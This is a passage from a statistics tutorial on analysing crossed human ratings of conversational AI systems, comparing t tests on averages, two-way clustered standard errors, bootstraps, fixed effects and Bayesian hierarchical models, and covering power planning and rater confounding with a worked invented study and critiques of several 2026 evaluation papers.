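*Recommendation-as-Experience* (2026), a study of conversational recommender systems, used Bayesian cumulative models with participant intercepts to analyze answers on a five-point scale. It measured each attitude with a single question and treated narrow credible intervals as a substitute for the usual reliability checks. But those intervals show how precisely the model estimates an average or a difference, and they would narrow with more participants even if each person answered almost at random.

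*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* fitted a model with crossed intercepts for dialogues and raters, mainly to estimate the variances. The study then used these variances to estimate how reliable the average of several ratings would be. Adding raters per dialogue improved reliability, but the gains soon became small. When the dialogues hardly differed on a quality, extra raters couldn't make up for the lack of real differences.

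Related models also appear in studies that measure what people achieve with AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted four Bayesian models of success and failure, which differed in whether they used partial pooling across tasks and whether they included a term for each participant's skill. They chose the model with both features, based on how well each model was estimated to predict unseen results. Each participant had only one kind of help, so an intercept was the right participant term.

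## When does a simpler analysis do as well?

An analyst who only wants to know whether system B beats system A can usually get a sound answer from the invented study without a hierarchical model. The simpler methods run in seconds, and some assume very little about how people's preferences are distributed. Each works only for some study designs, depending on who rated whose conversations.

### Averaging before testing

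The simplest remedy for repeated ratings is to average them. Each pair of conversations in the invented study has three differences, one from each rater. Averaging the three leaves 40 numbers, one per participant, and an ordinary t test checks whether their mean differs from zero. Averaging divides the rater and residual variances by three but leaves the participant variance alone, so each of the 40 numbers has a variance of

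0.5 + (0.4 + 1.6)/3 = 1.167

The standard error of their mean is √(1.167/40) = 0.171. Averaging by rater instead gives the 24 raw means from the discussion of partial pooling. Each has a variance of 0.82, so the standard error of their mean is √(0.82/24) = 0.185.

Both are smaller than the correct 0.206. The first test treats the 40 averages as independent, although R03's preference went into five of them. The second treats the 24 averages as independent, although each participant's conversations went into three of them.

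Each test would be right for a slightly different study. The figure of 0.171 would be correct if 120 people had each judged a single pair, because no rater's preference would repeat, and 0.185 would be correct if 120 participants had each supplied one pair for a single rater. A t test on the pair averages is enough for studies that recruit a new online worker for every judgement, since they come close to the first design.

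Analysing pair averages works less well the more the pairs share raters. Suppose all 24 raters judged all 40 pairs. Every pair average would then contain the same 24 preferences, so a panel that happened to favour B would raise all 40 averages equally. The t test calculates its standard error only from how much the averages differ from each other, so it would give about 0.12 when the correct value is 0.176.

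A simple analysis of nested data has to average at the right level. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. Averaging by paper gives 82 numbers, but those from the same scientist are not independent, because they reflect the same standards. If each paper had only one judge, averaging by scientist instead would account for the grouping by paper as well as by scientist.

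Luettgau and colleagues object that averaging discards variation and that a t test then treats an average of many ratings as no more precise than an average of a few. This loses no precision when raters have equal workloads, and surprisingly little when their workloads differ. Suppose one rater judged all 40 pairs and 20 others judged four each, still 120 assessments in total. The plain average of all the rows has a standard error of 0.281, because one rater's preference gets a third of the weight. Averaging within each rater first, and then across the 21 raters, lowers it to 0.223. The best possible weights, which the regression would use if the variances were known, give 0.222.

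### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error corrects the uncertainty of the average without changing the average. The one-way version allows errors to be correlated within a cluster but assumes they are independent across clusters (Cameron and Miller, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). To estimate the variance of the mean, the analyst subtracts the overall mean from every difference, sums the remainders within each cluster, squares those sums, adds the squares together, and divides by 120². If a cluster's remainders all have the same sign, they produce a large sum, which increases the estimated variance.

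With equal workloads, this gives almost the same result as averaging. Clustering by participant gives a variance of 0.0292 and clustering by rater gives 0.0342, but each again leaves out the other factor.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, solved the problem for groups that are not nested. Their method adds the two variances and subtracts the one for clustering by both factors at once. In the invented study, no rater judges the same pair twice, so the subtracted term is just the variance for independent differences:

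0.0292 + 0.0342 − 0.0208 = 0.0425

The square root is 0.206, the correct standard error.

The subtraction prevents double counting. The variance of a mean depends on the covariance of each difference with every difference, including itself, which gives a grid of 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. Most cells are zero because the two differences have no person in common. Clustering by participant sums the 360 cells in which both differences come from the same participant, and clustering by rater sums the 600 cells in which both come from the same rater. Both sums include the 120 diagonal cells, which pair each difference with itself, so the method subtracts those cells once.

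Clustering has a practical advantage over a mixed model because it makes no assumption about what the ratings in a cluster share. An analyst who fits `rating ~ x` to the 240 single ratings and clusters by participant and rater also gets 0.206. Leniency cancels out and the result accounts for repeated preferences, without the analyst having to remember to include slopes. The preferences don't have to be normally distributed. The method also works for choices between two systems, because Cameron and colleagues designed it to cover models for yes-or-no outcomes.

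The method does not estimate how much raters differ, and it gives no estimates for individual raters. In a small data set, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. The analyst still has to choose the clusters, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of terms in a regression.

### Clustering by reviewer in StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tutors for the GRE graduate admissions test, shows how much the second factor can matter. Fifty-one expert tutors completed 2,028 reviews. In each review, a tutor saw a student's marked pre-test and two AI-written lesson plans, and said which plan was better on each of eight criteria. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these preferences into three rankings: one for lesson planning, one for practice problems and one for all eight criteria.

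The main analysis clustered by pre-test, which accounts for several experts judging plans for the same student but not for experts reviewing more than one pre-test, as 39 of the 51 did. In an appendix, the researchers reanalysed the same scores, clustering by both reviewer and pre-test with the method from Cameron and colleagues. They took the cut-off for significance from a t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of reviewers.

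The study had found that Anthropic's Opus 5 differed significantly from nine of the 12 other entries in each ranking. With two-way clustering, the number fell to eight in each. The difference that lost significance was with Opus 4.8 (without extended reasoning) in lesson planning and on all eight criteria together, and with GPT-5.5 in practice problems.

One lost comparison per ranking is a small change for experts who averaged 40 reviews each. A likely reason is that the reviews were spread over 13 entries, so each expert saw each entry only about six times and a personal liking for one had few chances to repeat. If the same 51 people had made 2,028 comparisons of just two systems, the correction could have been much larger. The error bars in the main leaderboard still account only for the pre-tests.

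### The cluster bootstrap

A *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole clusters instead of single ratings. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes one for benchmark questions that a model answers several times. In the invented study, resampling whole raters keeps each rater's five differences together and gives about 0.185. Resampling whole participants gives about 0.171.

Drawing both at once seems the obvious way to get 0.206, and Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap does draw both. For a study of this size, however, it gives about 0.29. An assessment enters the new data set once for every time its participant was drawn, multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. The product of two random counts varies more than either count does, so the diagonal cells of the grid end up counting three times:

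(3 × 300 + 120 + 192)/14,400 = 0.084

Here the diagonal cells total 300, the off-diagonal cells that share a participant total 120, and those that share a rater total 192. In the film ratings Owen had in mind, each person and each film has hundreds or thousands of ratings, so the extra counting of the diagonal hardly matters. With three ratings per participant, it widens the interval by 40%. An analyst who wants to keep using bootstraps could resample participants, raters and single assessments in three separate runs, then combine the variances as in two-way clustering.

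### Fixed effects for raters

*Fixed effects* give each rater a separate coefficient with no pooling. As intercepts, they remove leniency completely, because the systems are then compared only within the same rater. This helps when raters saw the systems in different proportions. A hierarchical model with few ratings per rater removes only part of the leniency. With fixed intercepts, though, a rater who scored just one system adds nothing to the comparison.

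Fixed intercepts don't account for preferences, however. With fixed intercepts for participants and raters and no clustering, the standard error is close to the 0.131 from the intercepts-only model. Many economists therefore combine fixed intercepts, which handle the levels, with clustered standard errors, which handle everything else. In the invented study, this combination gives 0.206 again.

The analyst could also model each rater's preference as a separate fixed coefficient. The standard error then falls to 0.161, but the conclusion covers only these 24 raters. In models for choices or ordered categories, separate coefficients can also bias the estimated difference between the systems when there are many of them and each depends on few ratings.

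### Mixed models without priors

The closest alternative to the Bayesian regression is the same regression without priors, fitted to the differences in lme4 with an intercept for each participant and each rater. The fit takes well under a second. If it estimates the variances correctly, the standard error is 0.206. The variance estimates are rough with 24 raters and 40 participants, but the Bayesian fit is limited by the same data. The earlier sensitivity check showed that the choice of prior hardly changes the standard error with this many people.

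*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of whether AI-written explanations help people judge a prediction, used lme4 for its main analysis and refitted the model in a Bayesian package, brms, whenever it found no significant effect on accuracy. The refit makes sense because a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is small, whereas a posterior shows which effect sizes remain credible. However, the regressions gave each judged case its own intercept but didn't let the effect of the explanations vary by case. If the explanations helped with some cases and hurt with others, the Bayesian refit would be as overconfident as the original, and the researchers could wrongly rule out effects that matter.

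The table compares the methods when applied to the 120 differences.

| Analysis | Standard error | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all differences as independent | 0.144 | Repetition of participants and raters |
| Fixed preference for each rater, clustered by participant | 0.161 | Raters outside the study |
| Average by pair, or cluster by participant | 0.171 | Repetition of raters |
| Average by rater, or cluster by rater | 0.185 | Repetition of participants |
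| Two-way clustering | 0.206 | Nothing |
| Mixed model with both intercepts | 0.206 | Nothing |
| Bootstrap of participants and raters together | 0.290 | Nothing, but it counts residual noise three times |

### What happens with few people

With few clusters, the estimated variance is unreliable. In the pilot with four raters, the raters shared no participants, so averaging by rater is a complete analysis. Their mean preferences of −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 have a standard error of 0.289. Multiplying this by the usual 1.96 gives an interval that contains the true mean preference in only about 86% of such studies. The t distribution for four means gives a multiplier of 3.18 and an interval from −0.62 to 1.22.

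That interval is almost identical to the Bayesian interval with a half-Cauchy prior (−0.61 to 1.21), but it required no prior or sampler. It is also far more realistic than the interval of −0.34 to 0.94 from the mixed model that estimated the rater variance as zero. Some mixed-model software can apply a similar small-sample correction, but it helps little here because, once the estimated rater variance is zero, the correction also treats the 20 pairs as independent.

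The t interval and the Bayesian interval match closely partly by luck. If the four raters' means had been twice as far apart, the t interval would have been twice as wide, but the prior would have kept the Bayesian interval from widening as much. Over many such pilots, the t interval contains the true value about 95% of the time, provided the raters' means are roughly normally distributed, but its width varies a lot from one pilot to the next.

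A cluster bootstrap does worse. In the pilot, the spread of its results would be 0.25, and intervals of ±1.96 times that spread would contain the truth about 81% of the time. With 24 raters, coverage would be about 93%. The *wild bootstrap*, developed in econometrics, keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of its residuals. In simulations, it tends to be more accurate than the t distribution when one of two crossed factors has few clusters.

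In the other half of *StudentBench*, Northcutt and colleagues compared how much students learned in 2,139 sessions with AI tutors and 140 with human tutors. Some students came twice and the human tutors each taught several students, so the researchers put any sessions linked by a student or a tutor into one cluster. This method is sound, but chains of links can leave few clusters. The 140 human sessions formed only seven, and the largest held 102 sessions. In the invented study, the same rule would almost certainly put all 120 assessments into a single cluster, leaving no other cluster to compare it with.

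The researchers used a small-sample correction that estimates how many independent pieces of information the variance is based on, which was 1.59 here. The gain from AI tutoring was 0.58 percentage points smaller than the gain from human tutoring, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to 1.03. That interval is well within the equivalence limits of ±4.09 they had set.

That interval looks too narrow, though. Even with its wide t multiplier, it implies a standard error of about half a point. The average gain from human tutoring alone has a standard error of about 1.25 points when every session is treated as independent, and shared tutors should normally increase that figure. So many of the human sessions are in one cluster that their residuals largely cancel when summed, which may explain the small standard error. Ignoring the clusters would give an interval of roughly −2.7 to 1.6, which also supports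 equivalence. But neither interval gives much information about how far human tutors differ from each other. When the researchers grouped the sessions by tutor in a simpler model, they could not establish equivalence for either half of the test. They acknowledge that the small-sample approximation remains uncertain.

### The case for hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are the strongest advocates of hierarchical Bayesian models for AI evaluation. They argue that t tests need large samples and equal group sizes, handle only two levels at a time and require separate corrections for multiple comparisons. Their examples support some of these points better than others.

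In the first example, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. An ordinary unpaired t test accepts unequal numbers like these. They write that a t test would force the analyst to pad the smaller set or throw away part of the larger one, but that is true only of a paired t test, which doesn't apply here because the two sets contain different questions.

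In Luettgau and colleagues' results, the usual formula for a proportion gives nearly the same 95% intervals as the hierarchical model. For coding, the formula gives 44% to 50% and the model gives 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both give 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars are far too narrow, but they compare 95% credible intervals with bars that extend only one standard error on either side, and a 95% interval needs 1.96.

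The two methods do differ on overall performance. The average over all 8,025 answers is about 78% and mostly reflects reasoning, which most of the questions test. The hierarchical model puts the overall score midway between the two domains, as would averaging their two percentages. The model's interval for the overall score is much wider because it treats coding and reasoning as a sample from a larger population of domains. Performance across that population may be the right thing to estimate, but two domains provide very little information about it, so the interval's width depends heavily on the prior.

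In a second example, Luettgau and colleagues compared two AI models, and their hierarchical analysis found differences similar to those from t tests. The hierarchical approach was more useful in the third example, a set of tasks that AI agents attempted ten times each. The agents always solved some tasks and never solved others. An average with a bell-shaped error describes such results poorly, and a model that allowed success rates to vary in this way predicted them better than a simpler one.

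*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) more directly compares intervals that ignore the data's hierarchical structure, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The methods that ignored the structure gave biased estimates of performance. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates varied a lot with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

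The developers of HiBayES probably wrote this comparison, and they have a stake in its outcome. All the models compared are part of the HiBayES software, and its five developers appear together on the programme of an ICML workshop, *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026). Partial pooling and priors also keep estimates stable when data are scarce, even if those estimates are wrong. A bootstrap measures the spread of whichever estimate the analyst chooses, so if that estimate is unstable, a different average might fix the problem without a hierarchical model.

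### When the model gives narrower intervals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded in favour of mixed models for a different reason. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all questions like them. An organisation makes the same choice about raters when it decides whether it cares about its own panel or about people like them.

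According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the simple formula (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. The same intervals are wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because they include uncertainty from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, running each question more times narrowed the intervals, and a mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar estimates.

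A hierarchical model widens the interval when the simple method has ignored repetition, as with the 0.144 in the invented study, but it can narrow the interval when the simple method was valid but used the data inefficiently. For example, a mixed model fitted to all 22 language models can separate one model's ability from the difficulty of the questions by using results from the other 21 to estimate how hard the questions are.

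This precision depends on more assumptions. NIST says it holds only if the model is well specified, though mixed models provide some ways to check this. Mixed models also produce other useful findings. For example, chemistry questions on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were weak predictors of which questions the models would get wrong.

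### Why evalstats is not Bayesian

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) chose a conventional framework over a Bayesian one for evalstats, a software package that picks a statistical method automatically. He agrees that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies, and that posterior probabilities match the way people already read confidence intervals. His reasons are mostly practical. Users find priors hard to set, sampling takes longer, many of the intended readers expect conventional output, and some of the Bayesian intervals he tested were wider than necessary.

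Whether a simpler method does better depends on the kind of data. In Arawjo's simulations, a Bayesian method did best for the average difference between paired scores on a short rating scale. For paired right-or-wrong answers, a simple 2012 formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and it ran much faster. Most bootstrap methods gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo strongly advises against them at that size.

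These simulations don't establish how to analyse crossed ratings. The package takes one score per item and system, and Arawjo's worked example averages two raters' scores before the analysis. In the invented study, averaging this way gives the test on 40 pair averages, with its standard error of 0.171. Arawjo lists mixed models among possible future additions but notes that they are hard to fit to small samples.

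His package does have one advantage that the standard errors don't show, which is that people are more likely to use it than to fit a hierarchical model. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics at all, and a slightly imperfect interval is better than none.

### What the Bayesian regression adds

For estimating the average difference in a study like the invented one, the Bayesian regression adds very little to two-way clustering. An analyst with an estimate of 0.33 and a clustered standard error of 0.206 can draw a bell curve with that centre and spread. Under a flat prior, the curve gives the same probabilities as the earlier Bayesian analysis for B being better and for B's lead being large enough to matter.

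Simple methods are also easier to inspect. A reader can plot 40 averages and see whether two or three participants produced the whole effect, but few readers will check 137 unknowns. However, writing out a model makes its assumptions visible. A t test on pair averages assumes that no rater's preference repeats across pairs, and its output doesn't show that assumption.

Bayesian and conventional analyses both leave the analyst room to steer the result. Luettgau and colleagues concede that priors add choices, but reply that the analyst has to state them where others can criticise them. Conventional analyses involve choices such as how to average and which significance level to use. The choice of clusters can matter more than the priors or these other choices. In the invented study, the two-sided p-value is 0.02 if all the differences are treated as independent, 0.06 with pair averages, 0.09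 with rater averages and 0.12 with two-way clustering. An organiser who tries all four and reports only the first misleads readers, even though the analysis has no priors. Naming the grouping factors before collecting the data prevents this in either framework.

The regression is most useful when an organiser needs estimates for individuals or small groups rather than an overall average. The organiser may want to know, for example, which raters have unusual preferences, or whether a small group of teachers differs from the novices. Partial pooling improves such estimates. A non-Bayesian mixed model also provides partial pooling, but its intervals for individuals usually treat the estimated variances as if they were known exactly, so they tend to be too narrow. The Bayesian version accounts for the uncertainty in the variances, and it can combine partial pooling with ordered categories, several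 systems and information from an earlier study.

The choice of analysis therefore depends on the design and the question:

| Design or question | Analysis that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Every judgement comes from a different rater | t test on the average for each participant |
| Each rater judges several pairs, and no two raters share a participant | t test on the average for each rater |
| Raters and participants cross, with a few dozen or more of each; only the average difference matters | Two-way clustered standard errors, or a non-Bayesian mixed model with the right terms |
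| Raters saw the systems in different proportions | Fixed intercepts for raters, with two-way clustered standard errors |
| The conclusion concerns only a fixed panel of raters | Fixed preference for each rater, clustered by participant |
| Raters and participants cross, and there are only a handful of raters | Bayesian regression, reported under several priors |
| The question concerns individual raters or small groups of them | Hierarchical regression, preferably Bayesian |
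| Many ratings pile up at one end of the scale | Hierarchical regression for ordered categories |

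## How many participants and raters does a study need, and what can the model not correct?

The right analysis depends on the design, and organisers choose the design before anyone gives a rating. The variance formula behind the invented study's standard error of 0.206 also works for planning. With equal workloads, it is

variance of B's lead = 0.5/participants + 0.4/raters + 1.6/assessments

The numbers on top have to come from a pilot or an earlier study with similar people.

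### More ratings or more people

The table shows the formula's results for several ways of enlarging the study. The last column gives the power, which here is the chance that the 95% interval excludes zero if B's true lead is 0.33.

| Design | Participants | Raters | Assessments | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 40 | 24 | 120 | 0.206 | 36% |
| Twice the assessments per pair | 40 | 24 | 240 | 0.189 | 41% |
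| Twice the raters | 40 | 48 | 120 | 0.185 | 43% |
| Twice the participants, still three assessments per pair | 80 | 24 | 240 | 0.172 | 48% |
| Twice the participants and raters | 80 | 48 | 240 | 0.146 | 62% |
| Endless assessments from the original people | 40 | 24 | No limit | 0.171 | 49% |

Doubling the number of raters reduces the standard error slightly more than doubling the number of assessments, even though it adds no ratings. If 120 raters judged one pair each, the standard error would be 0.171, the same as if the original 24 raters made an unlimited number of assessments.

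A second pair of conversations per participant can also be better than more ratings of the first. Suppose half of the participant variance of 0.5 comes from chance in the particular pair of conversations. With 240 assessments in total, two pairs per participant with three raters per pair would give a standard error of 0.181, compared with 0.189 for one pair with six raters.

For 80% power to detect a true lead of 0.33, the standard error has to be about 0.118, which requires roughly 123 participants, 74 raters and 369 assessments. A small study's estimate of the lead can easily be too high, so planning for the smallest lead that would matter is safer. If that lead is 0.25, the study needs about 214 participants, 128 raters and 640 assessments.

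For a fixed budget, the best number of participants, raters or assessments is proportional to √(variance/cost). If a participant's session costs $30, training a rater costs $60 and an assessment costs $10, the invented study would cost $3,840, and its mix of participants, raters and assessments would be almost ideal. If training a rater cost only $10, the same budget would pay for 50 participants, 78 raters and 156 assessments, and the standard error would fall to 0.159.

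### Why power can stop rising

Power in the invented study never gets above 49%, however many assessments the same people provide. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes this ceiling for psychology experiments in which people respond to a set of faces or words. Suppose an experiment uses eight faces, four in each condition, and differences between faces account for 30% of the variance. The paper's formula implies that even with unlimited people, the experiment would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 20% of the time. With 32 faces, the limit would be about 70%. In one research area the paper mentions, studies averaged 80 people but only 12 targets to respond to.

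Judd and colleagues recommend enlarging whichever sample is smaller or has the larger variance. These two rules conflict in the invented study, where participants vary slightly more but there are fewer raters. With assessments held at 120, adding raters helps more: ten extra raters reduce the variance by 0.0049, compared with 0.0025 for ten extra participants.

They also show that, for the same number of responses, giving each person different material is always more powerful than giving everyone the same material. If all 24 raters in the invented study judged the same five pairs, there would still be 120 assessments, but the standard error would be 0.361. When there isn't enough material for everyone, a compromise is to split people into groups and give each group its own items. If 30 people give 15 responses each, the study needs 15 items when everyone sees the same ones, 45 when there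 are three groups, and 450 when nobody shares any.

### More conversations or more raters per conversation?

For a fixed number of assessments, the formula gives a smaller standard error for an average difference when the assessments are spread over more conversations. With 24 raters and 120 assessments in total, the standard error is 0.185 for 120 pairs assessed once each, 0.206 for 40 pairs assessed three times, and 0.268 for 12 pairs assessed ten times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar pattern in real ratings, where rankings of systems were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that supports the same conclusion for large budgets, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

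Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the number of ratings a study needs, and the best number of raters per item, depend on what the evaluation measures. They simulated two AI models, one that labels items exactly as people would and one that does so with added noise, and looked for the design that could tell them apart with the fewest ratings. On data fitted to safety ratings of chatbot conversations, comparing majority labels took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per conversation, while comparing the whole distribution of opinions took 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation.

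In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice suits evaluations of how well a model reproduces the range of human opinion, but not comparisons of two average ratings. The design with 80 raters per conversation had only about six conversations. The simulation degraded the worse model by the same fraction on every item, which probably makes designs with few items look better than they would be in practice.

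The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also treated ratings of different items as independent, even though most raters judge several. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, corrected this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of the raters. In one data set, raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20. When the resampling ignored the batches, seven of the eight measures needed 500 ratings to detect the noisier model. When it kept batches and their raters together, four of those seven needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. The exact increases are uncertain because the researchers tried only a few budgets. Still, an organiser who plans as if every rating came from a new person will recruit too few people.

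### Estimating power by simulation

The variance formula assumes equal workloads and a simple average. Real studies have dropouts, uneven workloads, ordered categories and sometimes a complicated regression. Simulation can handle all of these.

The analyst chooses a true lead and a variance for each source of variation. A program then draws a leniency and a preference for every simulated participant and rater, assigns raters to conversations as the real study would, adds residual error and rounds the results to whole ratings. The analyst fits the planned regression to the simulated data and checks whether the interval for the lead excludes zero. After 1,000 repetitions, the share of intervals that exclude zero estimates the power, with a simulation standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points.

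Repeating the exercise with a true lead of zero shows how often the analysis produces a false winner. For the invented study, an intercepts-only regression would do so about 21% of the time, so the organiser could discover that the model lacks the necessary slopes before paying anyone.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses simulation in this way to choose the numbers of items and ratings before collecting more data. Judd and colleagues provide a web application that calculates power directly for standard designs with two crossed or nested groups.

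The accuracy of these calculations depends on the assumed variances. If the variance of raters' preferences were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the study planned for 80% power would have only 66%. It therefore makes sense to repeat the simulation over a range of variances, or to draw them from the posterior of a model fitted to pilot data.

### When raters see only one system

Suppose 12 raters judge only system A and the other 12 judge only B. Preferences aside, the measured lead is then

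B's real lead + average leniency of B's raters − average leniency of A's raters

The data contain information only about the total. Quality and leniency are *confounded*, meaning that the ratings can't separate them.

If organisers randomly assign different raters to each system, the model can at least account for the uncertainty this adds. Differences in leniency alone would contribute 0.32 to the standard error, more than the original study's entire standard error. If the assignment isn't random, the estimate is biased. For example, if teachers judge A, novices judge B, and teachers score everything half a point lower, the estimate shifts half a point in B's favour. More ratings would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Having the same raters judge both systems avoids the problem.

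Confounding can also affect part of a study whose main comparison is sound. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5-based system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated patients. Some of the four raters had also supplied human consultations. The researchers made sure that nobody rated their own, though four separate raters would have been ideal. The AI led by 1.75 points on a five-point scale in Chinese-language cases and by 0.91 in English ones.

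One rater, R3, judged only Chinese cases and gave the AI the largest lead, 2.34 points. Without R3, the AI's lead on Chinese cases fell to about 1.3 points, roughly halving the gap between the languages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether R3 was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more. Different audiologists also handled the Chinese and English cases, so a rater term could not have isolated the effect of language.

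### What four raters can show

Across both languages, the AI audiologist led by 1.35 points, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 1.54. Two of the four raters scored each consultation, giving 232 ratings. The interval comes from a paired t test on the 58 case averages, so it treats cases as independent even though the same four raters' preferences recur across them.

Those preferences varied, with leads from 0.64 to 2.34 points. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis four times, leaving out a different rater each time. The lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60, so no single rater produced the result. But none of the repetitions accounted for how much a new rater might differ from the remaining three.

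The *jackknife* method converts such leave-one-out estimates into a standard error. Their range alone implies a standard error of at least 0.31 for the variation between raters. With the t multiplier of 3.18 for four raters, the 95% interval would be at least as wide as 0.4 to 2.3. This calculation is rough, partly because raters saw different cases. All four raters favoured the AI, which supports the direction of the result, but the size of the effect for audiologists in general is much less certain than the published interval implies.

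A hierarchical model would also have too few raters to estimate precisely how much their preferences vary. If four raters' measured preferences have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 2.6 points. With 24 raters, it would run from about 0.5 to 1.0.

### Who the raters represent

The rater term describes variation within the pool the raters came from. If all the raters are crowdworkers, the interval applies to similar crowdworkers, and the ratings contain no information about how much teachers or doctors would disagree.

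*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed and the two experts agreed, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of these reversals could also have happened if all four raters had come from the same group, because the two experts disagreed on half of all the comparisons.

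The six models nevertheless ranked in the same order with either pool, which Jha calculated was partly luck. Switching pools moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, enough to change the order of at least two of the six models in 28% of resampled data sets. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance would be 86%. A change of pool may therefore reorder models with close win rates, but it probably won't reverse a large lead.

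The same problem affects conversations and scenarios. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised experiments that tested people on a short list of words. Researchers treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed, so their tests supported conclusions about those words only, yet they wrote as if the results applied to the whole language. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. One solution is to give every participant different words, and R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* confirms that the usual test then gives correct results. Judd and colleagues suspect that the fallacy explains many failed replications.

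Suppose the invented study had used only four scenarios, and B's lead varied between scenarios with a variance of 0.2. This would add 0.2/4 = 0.05 to the variance of the average lead and raise its standard error from 0.206 to 0.304. Even with unlimited people, the standard error would not fall below 0.224. With 49 scenarios, as in *LearnLM*, the same variation would add only 0.004 to the variance. A follow-up study should therefore use new scenarios as well as new people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new stimuli for psychology replications, and often more of them.

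Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument in 2022 to other features of a study, such as the task, the instructions and the research site. When a study uses only one set of instructions, nobody can estimate from its data how much the result would change under different instructions, so the interval leaves out that uncertainty. Yarkoni urged researchers to vary more of these features or make narrower claims.

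Daniël Lakens and two colleagues replied that nobody can define the full set of ways to study a psychological concept, so there is no population to sample from. They also argued that researchers already have established ways to test whether a claim generalises, such as trying to refute it in new conditions. The objection is strong for the possible wordings of a question, which are open-ended, but weaker for raters and scenarios, because an organiser can usually say which users and tasks the chatbot is for and sample from those.

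### Errors that everyone shares

A bias that affects every rating equally doesn't make people differ from each other, so it doesn't increase the estimated variances or widen the interval.

Suppose every participant talks with A first and B second, and second conversations score 0.2 points higher because people have learned how to phrase their requests. If B's real lead is 0.13, the study will tend to find 0.33. The original interval, −0.07 to 0.73, still contains the real lead. A study 17 times as large would have a standard error of 0.05 and an interval of about 0.23 to 0.43, which excludes it. Starting half of the participants with each system removes this bias from the average, and a term for order in the regression estimates the size of the order effect.

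A poor question is harder to fix. If raters score how confident a chatbot sounds, no regression can turn their scores into a measure of accuracy. The audiology study has a milder version of this problem. Its researchers used the same 21-item scoring guide to develop the AI's instructions and to judge the final consultations, while the human audiologists never saw it. Some of the AI's lead may reflect familiarity with the guide. More raters wouldn't solve this, and Li and colleagues point out that hiding the source of each consultation doesn't either, because all the raters used that guide.

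### Checking the model

Before using the regression on real ratings, the analyst can check whether it recovers the known answers in the simulated data from the planning stage. Over many simulated studies, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true lead. If far fewer do, the formula may lack a term, or the data file may contain a mistake. For example, if rater numbers restart at 1 in each batch of conversations, the software may treat several people as one.

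After fitting the model to the real data, the analyst can run a *posterior predictive check* by repeatedly drawing parameter values from the posterior and using each draw to simulate a new data set with the same design. If the real data look unusual compared with the simulated data, the model does not capture some feature of the real data.

Some comparisons between simulated and observed data miss flaws in the model. An intercepts-only regression for the invented study might reproduce the histogram of all 240 ratings quite well. But the variance of the 24 raters' mean preferences is about 0.82 in the study and would be about 0.41 in data simulated from that regression. Fewer than 1% of the simulated data sets would reach 0.82, so this comparison reveals the missing slopes. Other useful comparisons are the share of top scores for each system and the variation between participants' mean differences.

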